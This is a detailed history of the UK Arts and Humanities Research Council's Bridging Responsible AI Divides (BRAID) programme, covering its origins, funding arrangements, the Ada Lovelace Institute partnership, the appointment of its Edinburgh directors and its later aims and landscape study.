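# How the Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) programme began: the UK Arts and Humanities Research Council's responsible AI initiative, 2022 to 2026

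## How the research council designed the programme, 2019 to June 2022

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is a British research programme on responsible artificial intelligence. Its purpose is to connect research in the arts, humanities and social sciences with the work of companies, policymakers and regulators. Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct it from the University of Edinburgh. According to *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, the programme page of its funder, UKRI, it began in October 2022 and will run until May 2029. It was originally called Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem.

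BRAID is funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the public body that funds academic research in subjects such as history, philosophy, languages and design. AHRC is one of seven research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. AHRC's main partner in BRAID is the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute on data and AI. The institute dates from early 2018 and depends on the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, for funding.

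"Responsible AI" roughly means developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and reduce harm, but the term has no agreed definition. When a prospective applicant asked for AHRC's view in May 2022, the council replied in its published answers, *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2022), that this was "a big philosophical question" which it had not tried to settle. It expected the programme to explore how responsibility differs between settings, since what is acceptable in finance may not be acceptable in healthcare.

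### Earlier work with the Ada Lovelace Institute

AHRC had funded work on AI ethics for some time before it had a programme. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute began advising the council on how to support the field, and the two soon set up a research network. When the institute advertised for a part-time network director that year, it offered up to £195,000 for one year and explained the problem it and AHRC had in mind. Plenty of principles for ethical AI already existed, such as fairness and transparency, but they were too general to guide anyone through a new and difficult case. The people thinking about such cases worked in philosophy, design, engineering and computer science, and had no common vocabulary.

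AHRC announced the network, called JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI), on 5 February 2020 (Research Professional News, *AHRC and Ada Lovelace Institute launch AI ethics network*, 2020). Alison Powell of the London School of Economics (LSE) directed it. Her team started by mapping the field, using authors, institutions and keywords from thousands of academic papers. Powell reported in *JUST AI* (2021) that research on racial justice was not central to the conversation, and that the team responded by asking AHRC for fellowship money.

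The result was a £40,000 fund, which opened on 10 August 2020 according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI Visiting Fellowship*. It drew 98 proposals, and four won £10,000 each for six months' work. The institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020) described the winning projects. One examined the algorithms used in UK visa applications, and another planned to re-enact the 1956 Dartmouth study on AI as collective art. That many proposals for four small awards is decent evidence of demand, although the applicants included artists and policy researchers as well as academics, and the subject was racial justice in particular. JUST AI began with a one-year plan but ran as a pilot until 2022, when it moved to the LSE.

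AHRC also supported three research projects at the institute, each with outside partners:

- With the BBC, the institute studied how public broadcasters might build their values into recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or read next. AHRC gave £100,000, and the work started on 1 June 2021, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) for ethics of recommendation engines project* (2021).
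- With the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, it looked at where AI and genomics might lead in combination. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New joint project with the Ada Lovelace Institute on AI and genomics* (2021) announced this in July 2021, with no figure for the cost and no mention of AHRC.
- With the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science, it examined how research ethics committees review AI projects. The team interviewed committee members from companies and universities, and recommended reviews at several stages of a project.

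The study of ethics committees has the clearest link to the programme. UKRI stated in *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* that AHRC had incorporated the study's recommendations into its new responsible AI programme, but did not specify which ones or how.

In 2021 AHRC ran two funding calls, both with a deadline of 21 September. UKRI's *Ethics in artificial intelligence research and development* invited academics to team up with an organisation in the early stages of building an AI system. Projects could cost up to £81,250, of which AHRC would pay 80%, or £65,000. One suggested topic was whether placing an ethicist inside an industry project works, an idea that reappeared in the 2022 plan. The other call, UKRI's *Explore the impact of artificial intelligence ethics on workplaces*, offered up to £50,000 towards projects costing up to £62,500, for studies of whether formal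 ethics codes change how people in an organisation behave.

Both sets of winners had to write a report advising AHRC on future funding. The timetable left little room for that advice to shape the programme's basic design, though it could have influenced later parts. AHRC planned to interview applicants in December 2021, the projects on embedding ethics could last a year, and the council's senior managers approved the plan for the new programme in March 2022. AHRC already had its aim in both calls, where it wrote that it wanted to "enable a responsible AI ecosystem", nearly the title it used a year later.

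In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a series of essays making the case for the arts and humanities in AI ethics. The philosopher John Tasioulas wrote the first. Vallor, later one of BRAID's two directors, argued in the second that the technology industry tries to optimise every human activity without asking what would be good to want. Vallor also wrote that history shows how old patterns of power persist in new tools, and that literature and art offer a wider choice of futures than the few science fiction books that people in Silicon Valley read. Powell's *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021), the third essay, urged more attention to what people do with technology in practice and less to procedures set by people in authority.

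AHRC did not cite these essays in its funding call, so it would go too far to call them a source of the design, but the council's thinking was similar. When asked in 2022 what the arts and humanities would add, AHRC pointed to ethics and philosophy. It wanted the programme to move beyond discussing ethics and work out what ethics means in practice, policy and governance, a problem close to the one the 2019 network call had described.

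### The policy setting

National policy gave AHRC a reason to ask for more money. In February 2021 UKRI, which had more than £1 billion invested in AI, published a review of its role in the field, *Transforming our world with AI*. The review listed "responsible and trustworthy" technologies among what UKRI would support, along with work across disciplines and sectors. It also proposed a connected national research community with a central organisation to convene it, building on the Alan Turing Institute.

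The UK government published its ten-year plan, the *National AI Strategy* (2021), that September. The strategy has three pillars: investing in the long-term needs of the AI ecosystem, ensuring that AI benefits all sectors and regions, and governing AI effectively. Under the first, the government promised a national AI research and innovation programme that would align funding across UKRI.

AHRC used the call for a programme director, UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, to tie its programme to the pillars on investment and governance. In the call, "AI ecosystem" means everyone who researches, develops, works with or uses AI. The council also expected the programme to support actions from a forthcoming government white paper on AI regulation. It did not tie the programme to the pillar on sectors and regions, which is a little odd because the outcomes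 it listed included wider adoption of responsibly developed AI, and it hoped to draw in researchers from outside the established centres.

The call used strongly economic language for an arts and humanities programme. AHRC wanted AI to be "responsible, ethical, and accountable by default", but also wanted regulation that would foster innovation and a public that would accept the technology. These aims can conflict if, for example, a study finds that people are right to distrust a system. AHRC allowed for this in places, such as when it asked applicants how they would build public trust "where it is justified".

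### From focus groups to a funding call

AHRC's *Equality Impact Assessment*, which the council completed on 16 May 2022, gives the sequence of the design work. (Public bodies use such assessments to check whether a policy might disadvantage particular groups.)

AHRC commissioned a review of the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of its past AI calls. The lessons it took from the review were to announce the call in advance, keep it open for longer, avoid running it across the whole summer break where possible, and hold question sessions followed by written answers for everybody.

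Consultation did more to change the programme itself. AHRC held four focus groups in January and February 2022 with people from industry, policy, regulation and research. It credited them with three features of the call: an interdisciplinary approach, the option of a job share for the director, and a move away from a "centre model". AHRC said it dropped the centre to make decision making more diverse and inclusive. The assessment does not record how many people took part, what kind of centre they had discussed, or whether anyone argued for keeping one.

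A single centre would have had a permanent staff and given ministers and companies one obvious place to go. It would also have concentrated money and influence in a field where AHRC wanted new voices. UKRI's review had favoured a central convening organisation a year earlier, though for AI research as a whole. In its answers to applicants, AHRC named no body that the director had to work with except the Ada Lovelace Institute, and warned against building the programme around any single UKRI institute or investment.

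AHRC only partly abandoned the centre model. It still planned to give one large grant to a host university, and it thought the director's team would most likely come from a single institution. Every bid also had to include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was to have a strategic role in decisions. AHRC kept control of the later funding for fellowships and larger projects, which it would distribute more widely through open competition.

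AHRC wanted a commitment of at least 60% of full-time hours, and it recognised that few people have a strong record in all three of the humanities, technical subjects and policy work. A job share would let two people combine their skills, and would suit applicants with caring responsibilities. The two could come from different universities. AHRC said it lacked the time to match potential partners, so the option was easiest for people who already knew each other.

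In March 2022, AHRC staff presented their justification, with a summary of the focus groups, to senior managers, who approved it that month. The council planned an advance notice for April and opened applications on 16 May.

Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who was AHRC's director of research, strategy and innovation from 2018 to 2022, was one of the people behind this work. He helped to develop the programme and contributed to the partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*, a notice from a later employer, the Institute for Ethics in AI. The notice does not separate his decisions from those of his colleagues. It matches the assessment on one point, since both mention evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, for its inquiry into AI.

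### The four planned pillars

The resulting programme had four parts, which AHRC also called pillars. One was the director's role, which was to provide leadership and be the programme's public face. Another was "ecosystem support", a loose term for activities that would bring people together and fill gaps in knowledge or skills. UKRI's examples in the call included evidence reviews, training materials, responses to government consultations and discussions with the public. The director's grant would pay for these two parts, and the director would work on them with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

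AHRC held a separate budget for around 20 fellowships and around five demonstrators. Each fellow would be an academic working with at least one organisation outside academia, such as a company, charity or public body. Eligibility was narrower than under JUST AI in 2020, when artists and a digital rights specialist won fellowships in their own right. The partnership requirement also fitted AHRC's new emphasis on getting research into use.

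In the 2022 plan, an "ethical AI demonstrator" would place ethics researchers in a technical team that already had, or was seeking, money from another part of UKRI or another agency. The researchers would help to develop and deliver that larger project. AHRC described this as "de-risking" their integration, which presumably meant that its money would make including them cheaper and safer for the technical team to try.

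The model's advantage is that an ethicist who joins at the start can influence what a team builds, rather than mostly just objecting to a finished system. But it relied on AHRC finding technical projects at the right stage, with leaders willing to let ethicists share in the decisions. AHRC also had little evidence on whether such placements worked, because the small projects meant to test them had barely had time to begin.

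### The announcement at London Tech Week

Science Minister George Freeman announced the programme during London Tech Week, 13 to 17 June 2022, as part of a £743.5 million package. The UK government's *Government funding boost for life-changing technologies* (2022) put the programme's budget at £8.5 million, including £3.5 million for the director's grant. The competition for that grant had already been open for about a month, and the deadline for registering interest with the Ada Lovelace Institute fell in the same week.

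In the same release, the government called the programme "the UK's first major research programme on AI ethics of this scale" and later, without mentioning scale, "first-of-its-kind". It named no earlier programmes for comparison.

UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was already running, with a budget usually put at £33 million, almost four times that of the new programme. It dealt with how to design, regulate and operate systems that act with some independence, so that people can rely on them, and ethics was part of that work. In its impact assessment, AHRC listed "sustained engagement" with Trustworthy Autonomous Systems among the activities that had informed the new call. One applicant remarked, in a question to the council, that much of the work on developing AI responsibly was already going on under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, another part of UKRI.

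The government's claim does not hold on size alone. It is defensible if "AI ethics" programme has the narrower meaning of one with ethics as its main subject. AHRC's programme met that description and had a humanities funder in charge, whereas Trustworthy Autonomous Systems also covered a good deal of engineering. AHRC's £8.5 million was also far more than it had offered for JUST AI or in the 2021 calls.

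At London Tech Week in June 2023, UKRI announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton. The 2023 award does not disprove the claim that AHRC's programme was first in 2022, but the consortium had much the same stated purpose and more than three times the programme's original budget. According to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, the consortium would create a "research and innovation ecosystem for responsible and trustworthy AI" and fund research across disciplines. The University of Southampton said the consortium would also coordinate the UK's AI research networks and programmes, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies it would work with.

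## The £3.5 million director's grant and the choice of Edinburgh, 2022

The director's grant was worth up to £3.5 million over three years, out of £8.5 million for the whole programme. Some accounts give £3.5 million as the total budget. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Professors to lead AHRC Programme on AI* described a "£3.5 million programme", as did the report on 2020 to 2022 from the Centre for Technomoral Futures, Vallor's research centre at the university.

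Taking £3.5 million from £8.5 million leaves £5 million for the fellowships and demonstrators. This figure is an inference, because AHRC did not give it in its papers for applicants, but it is consistent with the separate budget that AHRC's *FAQ Document* (2022) confirmed. If all £5 million went on the 20 planned fellowships and five planned demonstrators, the average award would be £200,000.

### How the money worked

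UK research councils usually pay 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of what the university spends on buildings, libraries and administration. The university covers the other 20%. Councils pay certain costs, called exceptions, in full.

The call was easy to misread on this point. AHRC wrote that £3.5 million was available and that it would fund 80% of the full economic cost, which could describe a £3.5 million project with £2.8 million from AHRC. When an applicant asked, AHRC explained that £3.5 million was the limit on its own contribution, counting both the costs it paid at 80% and the exceptions it paid at 100%. It expected exceptions to make up around 30% of that contribution (in another answer it said "at least 30%"). On those terms, the largest possible award would look like this:

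| | Full cost | AHRC pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions, at 100% | £1.05 million | £1.05 million | nothing |
| All other costs, at 80% | £3.06 million | £2.45 million | £0.61 million |
| Total | £4.11 million | £3.5 million | £0.61 million |

So the host university would pay about £0.61 million. AHRC told applicants it had "no specific expectations of co-investment" from hosts, but this can only have meant money on top of the usual 20%. It also said the full cost could exceed £3.5 million if a third party had already committed the extra funding. The full cost of a maximum award is above £3.5 million anyway, so this condition makes sense only for costs beyond what AHRC and the university would cover.

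The grant could pay for salaries, support staff, overheads and some of the director's time, but not for somebody to take over the director's teaching.

The winner had to spend the exceptions outside its own institution. In the call, AHRC reserved at least £288,000 a year of this money for the Ada Lovelace Institute, or £864,000 over three years. That is about a quarter of a £3.5 million award and more than four fifths of the £1.05 million in the table. The remaining £186,000, or £62,000 a year, had to cover all other outside organisations combined, unless the winning team set aside more than the minimum. The director could use some of it for small funding calls.

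AHRC set the term at three years to match the government's spending review period, for which ministers had fixed budgets in advance. A later spending review might provide more funding, and the council made it part of the director's job to help secure longer-term funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Programme Director for Enabling a responsible AI ecosystem* (2022) dated the programme 2022 to 2026, although three years from November 2022 would end in November 2025. The institute did not explain the difference. It may have been counting fellowships and demonstrators that would start later than the director's grant, or using financial years.

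### The competition

Applicants first had to send AHRC an expression of interest by 4pm on 15 June 2022. This was a form with their contact details and up to 1,000 characters on their experience of working with industry, regulators and researchers, whose goals and pace of work differ.

AHRC's *How to engage with the Ada Lovelace Institute regarding proposals* (2022) sets out the next steps. AHRC would check within three working days that the applicant was eligible, then pass the form to the institute. The institute would arrange a meeting to discuss the partnership, although AHRC warned that the institute might not have the capacity to meet everyone. The institute would then decide whether to provide a letter of support, and no one could apply without one.

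Full proposals were due on 26 July, just under six weeks after the deadline for expressions of interest. The main document was a case for support of up to seven pages, which had to include a plan for managing the partnership with the institute and explain how the bid related to the institute's strategy. A panel of experts would draw up a shortlist, and some of its members would interview the candidates online. AHRC promised that the panel would include researchers from its own subjects and those of other councils, and people from industry, charities and government.

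The grant had to start by 14 November. The winning team had to submit a delivery plan to AHRC within three months of starting, and AHRC expected the director to set up an advisory group.

For its own planning, AHRC estimated that it would receive about ten proposals. That is a small field for £3.5 million, but the conditions were demanding:

- The job took at least 60% of full-time hours, and two people sharing it could each do more than half of that.
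- At least half of the work had to fall within AHRC's remit, although the director could come from any discipline.
- Nobody on the director's team could apply for the later fellowships or demonstrators, because the team would help to shape those competitions.

The ban on applying for later awards was a drawback for anyone who mainly wanted money for their own research. AHRC told applicants that what the grant funded would "not be a traditional research project".

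AHRC listed thirteen unweighted criteria in the call. It wanted activities of lasting benefit to responsible AI in the UK, a good strategy for working across universities, industry and policy, and a plan to bring more researchers into the field. The panel would also consider diversity, value for money and how well the bid used the partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute. AHRC specified that the team should have research excellence in any subject and a record of delivering complex programmes on time and within budget. A team without a senior academic or an experienced manager would have struggled to show such a record.

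### The Ada Lovelace Institute's double role

The institute decided which applicants could submit a proposal, and it then had a representative on the panel that judged the proposals.

AHRC said it chose the institute as its collaborating partner mainly because of the institute's "unique, independent position in the UK landscape" and because the programme's objectives matched the institute's strategy for 2021 to 2024. The strategy's goals included investigating the inequalities that data and AI cause, and rebalancing power over both. The strategy was due to end about a year before the director's grant did, so applicants had to align a three-year plan with a strategy that covered only part of that period.

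AHRC's papers describe no competition for the partner's role. In its background paper for applicants, the Ada Lovelace Institute said its relationship with AHRC had let it shape the council's approach to AI ethics, including a funding programme "geared towards impact in policy and practice". The institute had therefore advised AHRC on how to fund the field before receiving AHRC funding itself. This is not very surprising in a small field, and AHRC was open about the history. But its stated reasons for choosing the institute were their work together and the institute's strategy, and they included no comparison with other candidates.

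There is a decent argument for requiring the letter, because the institute would work closely with the director for three years and deliver much of the ecosystem support, with only 24 staff and other commitments. Appointing a director whose plans the institute thought unworkable would have been a bad start for everyone. The institute was also due the same minimum sum whoever won, so it had no obvious financial reason to prefer one bid over another. AHRC expected the institute to support several bids, and told applicants that it would back strategies different from its own, provided there was "a degree of alignment".

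The letter came before any expert review, so a strong applicant whom the institute declined to support would never reach the panel. AHRC mentioned no appeal. The published guide to what the institute wanted was rather vague. For example, the institute hoped for a director who "views impact as multi-dimensional and relational". It was clearer in asking for experience of running a research programme with partners inside and outside universities. AHRC said that there was no minimum requirement and that the institute was keen to hear from more diverse voices, but a preference for people who have already run a programme tends to favour those who are well established.

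The letter was close to a formality if the institute supported nearly all applicants, but if it refused half, it did a large part of the selection itself. AHRC does not appear to have published how many expressions of interest or letters there were, or to have said whether the institute's representative scored bids as other panel members did.

The rules on later awards were looser for the institute than for the director's university. AHRC had barred the director's team from applying because the team would help to shape the calls. The institute would also contribute to the scope and content of those competitions, but it could host a fellow (which is different from applying for a grant) or take part in a demonstrator if it discussed this with the director.

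### The appointment of Vallor and Luger

AHRC appointed Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger as joint directors. The grant went to Edinburgh because both worked there and the director's university had to submit the application. The call was for a director, and the role had no fixed base, so AHRC was not choosing a location.

Vallor, a philosopher, moved from the United States in February 2020 to become Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence. Vallor also directed the Centre for Technomoral Futures, a part of the university's interdisciplinary Edinburgh Futures Institute that studies the ethics of AI and data. Luger held a chair at the School of Design in human-data interaction, the study of how people understand and deal with data about themselves. According to the University of Edinburgh, Luger also co-directed its Institute of Design Informatics and was director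 of research innovation for Edinburgh College of Art.

The pair's backgrounds fitted the call well. Philosophy and design are both AHRC subjects, which would have made it easier to meet the 50% rule. Luger's work also has close links to computing, and the job share was meant to allow that sort of mix. The wider team included experts in law, art, health and informatics.

Vallor already had experience of the kind of project AHRC was asking for. The Centre for Technomoral Futures reported that Vallor led a £673,000 study of who is responsible when autonomous systems act, with the Scottish Government, the NHS AI Lab and the software company SAS as partners. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the study, which began in January 2022. Vallor was also a co-investigator on a £3.2 million project on the governance of autonomous systems. Vallor had chaired the Scottish Government's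 Data Delivery Group since March 2020 and gave evidence to the Scottish Parliament in June 2022, during the competition.

The centre also reported winning more than £4 million in competitive grants. That total probably includes the AHRC money, since the £673,000 study and the £3.5 million director's grant already add up to £4.17 million, so it should not count as evidence of the centre's record before the award.

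AHRC does not appear to have published the scores, the shortlist, the number of proposals or the panel's reasons for preferring their bid. In the university's announcement, Allan Sudlow, AHRC's director of partnerships and engagement, praised the pair's "expert leadership", and Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, welcomed the appointment, but neither compared them with other candidates. Without the rival bids, it is impossible to tell whether theirs won clearly or narrowly.

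The date of the decision is also uncertain. The Centre for Technomoral Futures dated the successful bid to November 2022, while UKRI dates the start of the programme to October. A project page from Luger's institute, the Institute for Design Informatics, gives the start date as 1 November. If the grant started then, AHRC must have chosen the directors by the end of October, and the centre's date may refer to the formal award or the announcement. All three dates are compatible with AHRC's deadline of 14 November. The centre also expected Vallor to co-direct the programme "from 2023-2025", three calendar years that roughly match the original three-year term.

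The grant's reference number seems to be AH/X007146/1. It appears in the funding details of *Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), a BRAID study of the field's history, but without a value or dates. The Edinburgh sources give £3.5 million, which is AHRC's maximum. That figure is probably rounded, and the actual award could have been slightly lower.

The Nuffield Foundation later appointed Vallor to the Ada Lovelace Institute's Oversight Board, which leads the institute's strategic development. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board member* is undated, but it describes Vallor as co-director of BRAID, a name the programme took in 2023, so the appointment came after the award.

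### "Beyond a few established centres"

In its equality impact assessment, AHRC wrote that it wanted to widen the research base "beyond a few established centres" and have more of the UK's regions represented, so it offered remote and hybrid working. It also noted that the Scottish school holidays would begin while applications were open, which might make applying harder for parents in Scotland.

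AHRC did not name the established centres. Edinburgh is far from London, so the award helped regional balance somewhat. But the university is large and already had a research centre for AI ethics and a part in two projects on autonomous systems, so it would count as established by almost any definition.

The competition's rules made this result fairly likely. A host had to be able to cover about £0.6 million of the cost of a full award and propose a team that had run complex programmes before. Smaller universities could have applied, alone or together, but AHRC left them to find their own partners.

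The requirement to spend 30% outside the host did little to change this, since most of that money was for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The director's team could still help researchers elsewhere through events, training and new partnerships, but other universities would have to seek funding mainly from the roughly £5 million that AHRC had kept for fellowships and demonstrators.

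## The new name and the stated aims, 2023

The programme changed its name between the directors' appointment in late 2022 and June 2023. In the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the appointment, an AHRC director called the programme Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem. By June 2023, UKRI was inviting applications for preparatory projects under the name Bridging Responsible AI Divides.

In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), a history of the field, Fabio Tollon and Vallor explained that the programme took the name "because an ecosystem cannot be divided". They meant a healthy ecosystem, whose parts depend on each other and stay connected, whereas AHRC had used "AI ecosystem" for a group of people, which can be divided. In AI, they wrote, barriers between disciplines, places, institutions, sectors, professions and communities often block those connections. The new name therefore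 describes the main obstacle to the goal expressed in the old name.

The directors, Luger and Vallor, had presented the new name in a June 2023 essay for UKRI. They liked the image of braiding and connected it to Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century computing pioneer, who compared an early design for a computer to a loom. IHBC, a professional body for building conservation, reposted the full text as *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*.

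The essay is mostly about the divide between technical and humanistic knowledge. Luger and Vallor argued that modern education teaches people to build technology separately from teaching them to judge what it is for, and treats moral and creative judgement as a "soft" skill. They also described how universities, companies and regulators have different vocabularies, methods and incentives, so research on responsible AI often fails to reach the people who could use it. They added that communities that live with the effects of AI know things that everyone else tends to neglect until it is too late.

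By 2025, Tollon and Vallor had added a divide within the field. Some researchers work on present harms such as discrimination and fraud, while others worry that a future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Tollon and Vallor counted both groups as part of responsible AI, but thought the two groups disagreed deeply about priorities and methods.

### How the aims changed

AHRC's 2022 call, the directors' essay and UKRI's programme page each set out what the programme is for. The last column of this table gives UKRI's four aims in shortened form. UKRI last updated the page in October 2026, so the wording may be later than 2023.

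| | AHRC's call, 2022 | Directors' essay, June 2023 | UKRI's programme page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | AI that is "responsible, ethical, and accountable by default" | The same, so that AI's power is morally and politically legitimate | Learn from earlier work what stands in the way of a mature responsible AI ecosystem |
| Arts and humanities | One group of disciplines among several | A source of the values and judgement that AI needs | A fuller and more central place in the field |
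| The public | More understanding, trust and acceptance of AI | A say in AI's future, and accountability to the people it affects | More honest and diverse conversations about a positive vision for AI |
| Business | Economic growth and wider adoption of AI | Adoption of responsible practices, including by small firms | Wider access to responsible AI knowledge, with its value shown in practice |

The biggest change concerns the public. In the call, AHRC expected the programme to increase public acceptance of AI, and consumer demand to drive adoption in turn. It described this as part of a "virtuous circle" between policy and practice.

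Luger and Vallor instead called AI a vast new social power, comparable to writing or the steam engine. They argued that democratic societies decided centuries ago that power is unjustifiable if it is opaque, unconstrained and unaccountable to the people subject to it. On this view, low public acceptance of AI could be a reasonable response to how companies and governments use it.

The directors still wanted people to trust AI, but they identified a lack of "accountability and answerability" as a key obstacle to earning that trust. This puts the burden of earning trust on whoever builds and controls the technology. AHRC used "adoption" to mean more organisations and consumers taking up responsibly developed AI, whereas the directors mostly used it to mean organisations taking up responsible ways of developing and using AI.

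The shift was limited. AHRC had already included accountability in its main aim, and had asked applicants to build trust only where it was justified. The directors repeated the ambition to keep the UK at the forefront of AI research and deployment, and UKRI still explains its investment partly by the need for AI that "businesses will adopt". Some of the difference probably comes from the audience, since a funding call, unlike an essay for general readers, has to show how it serves government policy. But the directors also left out two of AHRC's stated outcomes, economic growth and public acceptance.

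### The work promised in the essay

Luger and Vallor promised five main kinds of work:

- They would supervise a "landscape study" of responsible AI, covering its recent history, its continuing problems and what it needed in order to last.
- Co-investigators in machine learning, law, the creative arts, social sciences and journalism would lead research on themes, exploring how the arts and humanities could improve technical work.
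- The team would build lasting ways for knowledge to move between disciplines, sectors and communities, and would hold public events and online forums.
- It would help policymakers, regulators and companies to adopt responsible AI. The directors wanted to reach small and medium-sized firms, which they thought the field had largely neglected in favour of big technology companies.
- It would conduct "deep dives" with policymakers and regulators into why AI is so often unaccountable to the people it affects, building on the Ada Lovelace Institute's research into public attitudes.

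The thematic work included an event at Science Gallery London under the theme "Inspired Innovation". Artists showed their work and discussed the results of a survey on AI and artists, then discussed intellectual property and tried to write a consensus statement.

The interest in small firms came partly from the funder. In its 2022 answers to applicants, AHRC said it hoped the programme would help small firms and micro-businesses cope with new regulation and introduce AI safely. The directors' version puts less weight on getting these firms to use more AI.

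They also announced scoping projects, a stage missing from the 2022 plan. These would come before the demonstrators and prepare for testing responsible AI tools and approaches in real settings. This was a sensible addition, given how little evidence AHRC had for its original model. Fellowships would follow in a second call later in the year.

The essay contains almost no targets, so it is hard to judge the programme against it. AHRC had asked applicants to explain how they would measure progress, so the delivery plan may contain more specific commitments.

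### The BBC's role and the launch event

AHRC had told applicants that existing partnerships were welcome and would count in the assessment, though it had not asked for the BBC specifically. The BBC may well have entered the programme as an existing partner in Edinburgh's bid, but it could also have joined after the award. It had worked with the institute on recommendation systems in 2021, with AHRC funding.

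In June 2023 the directors described the Ada Lovelace Institute as their delivery partner and said they would have "the help of researchers from the BBC", mainly in moving knowledge between universities, policy and industry. UKRI's call for scoping projects that month named only the institute as a collaborating partner. UKRI's programme page now lists the BBC as a full partner, through its Research and Development department.

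The BBC also offered to host BRAID fellows. The University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI* listed it among the participating organisations, along with Microsoft Research and Inter IKEA. The BBC gave the programme a large organisation with its own practical decisions to make about AI, which the Ada Lovelace Institute could not easily provide. But what works at a public broadcaster with its own research department may not suit the small firms that the directors wanted to reach.

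BRAID held its launch event on 15 September 2023, almost a year after the programme officially started. The event took place at BBC Broadcasting House in London, according to the University of Edinburgh's video channel, which has a livestream recording of nearly four and a half hours.

Two other records differ on the place or the date. A guest's entry in the University of Dundee's *Launch of the BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) programme* gives the same date but places the event in Edinburgh. An exhibitor's entry, the University of Edinburgh's *Bridging Responsible AI Divides Programme Launch Event*, places it in London but dates it 23 September. The video channel is the best evidence because it belongs to the university that ran the event and holds the recording. The Dundee entry describes the launch as "in person/online", so Edinburgh may be there only as the lead university's location.

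The exhibitor showed a digital fashion film made with the computational designer Asad Khan. It used laser scanning to turn a designer's moving body into a cloud of points, and reflective clothing to cause errors in the scan, which became part of the image. The film is a good example of what the directors hoped artists would contribute, because it makes the weaknesses of a surveillance technology visible.

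### Starting without a definition

One objection to BRAID is that it began without defining responsible AI. In its 2022 call, AHRC defined "AI" broadly, to include systems that learn, reason, plan, interact with their surroundings or create things. It left "responsible" open because it thought the word's meaning would vary between settings.

Luger and Vallor agreed that the term had "no single agreed-upon meaning". They treated it as a name for many different demands that AI be legitimate as a source of social power. That summer, in a technology conference talk titled *Who is responsible for responsible AI?*, Vallor (2023) listed seven qualities of responsible innovation: trustworthy, fair, just, accountable, transparent, safe and beneficial. Most people would accept the list, but it does not settle what to do when the qualities conflict. For example, publishing the details of a fraud detection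 system makes it more transparent but also helps fraudsters avoid it.

In October, Alayande and Hampton (2023) took a firmer position in *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?* They considered a shared understanding of "responsible AI", based on the values of society in general, critical for achieving it in practice. They also wanted an outline of what each group involved should do.

This view has merit, because if nobody agrees on what responsible AI is, it is hard to tell whether a programme has produced more of it. A company can also pick a definition that it already meets. Tollon and Vallor themselves warned that companies may use narrow definitions to make their products look safer than they are.

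On the other hand, if AHRC had defined responsible AI in 2022, it would have done so before the programme had consulted anybody, and the definition would have been either too general to be useful or too closely tied to one sector. The scoping projects later asked what responsibility requires in schools, policing or the creative industries, which is a reasonable way to make progress without a definition.

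The working definition now on UKRI's programme page, about addressing ethical concerns and minimising risk, is fine as an introduction. But it doesn't specify whose concerns count or how much risk is acceptable, which are the questions people argue about.

### What the 2025 study concluded

Tollon and Vallor's history, which covers the 1950s to 2025, was the first part of the landscape study that the directors had promised. Tollon and Vallor found that the label "responsible AI" emerged in 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms used it for their own research programmes. It soon became mixed up with older labels such as "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI".

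They concluded that responsible AI now has four dimensions:

- a research agenda across many disciplines, to develop the knowledge and skills that would make AI socially and ethically acceptable
- a governance ambition, which companies and later governments expressed in principles, internal reviews and national strategies
- a desired type of product, meaning AI with responsible characteristics, whoever makes it
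- a broad community of people and organisations with a stake in AI

This describes how people use the term but does not define it. It still helps explain how two people can both support responsible AI and misunderstand each other. A company may have excellent principles, which belong to governance, and still sell a harmful product.

The study ends with seven lessons, some of them about the limits of what companies had already tried. Ethical frameworks and toolkits cannot keep up with a technology that changes so quickly, so Tollon and Vallor wanted more monitoring of AI systems after release. They argued that purely technical methods give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and injuries, than to injustice or psychological damage. They also argued that good intentions are not enough, giving the example of a team leader who can win promotion only by rushing out a product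 that the team considers unsafe.

Tollon and Vallor also wanted developers to involve people who are affected by AI but do not use it, and thought that AI could not last in a democracy without public trust. They wanted the field to deal with the economic, political and cultural forces behind AI, since ethics and law had not been enough to change its direction. Their final lesson is that responsible AI needs constant care and is never finished.

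That last point is plausible, but it does not fit well with the 2022 call, in which AHRC expected a "step change" in how people see and apply responsible AI by the end of the funding period. If the work can never be complete, BRAID needs another way to show that its money made a difference, and the study does not provide one.

The lessons also deserve some caution because Vallor co-directs BRAID and several of the lessons recommend the kind of work it funds. The study is a review of publications and events, so it cannot show that projects with artists and philosophers produce better AI than projects without them. Tollon and Vallor planned a second part for 2025 that would add the views of policymakers and practitioners.

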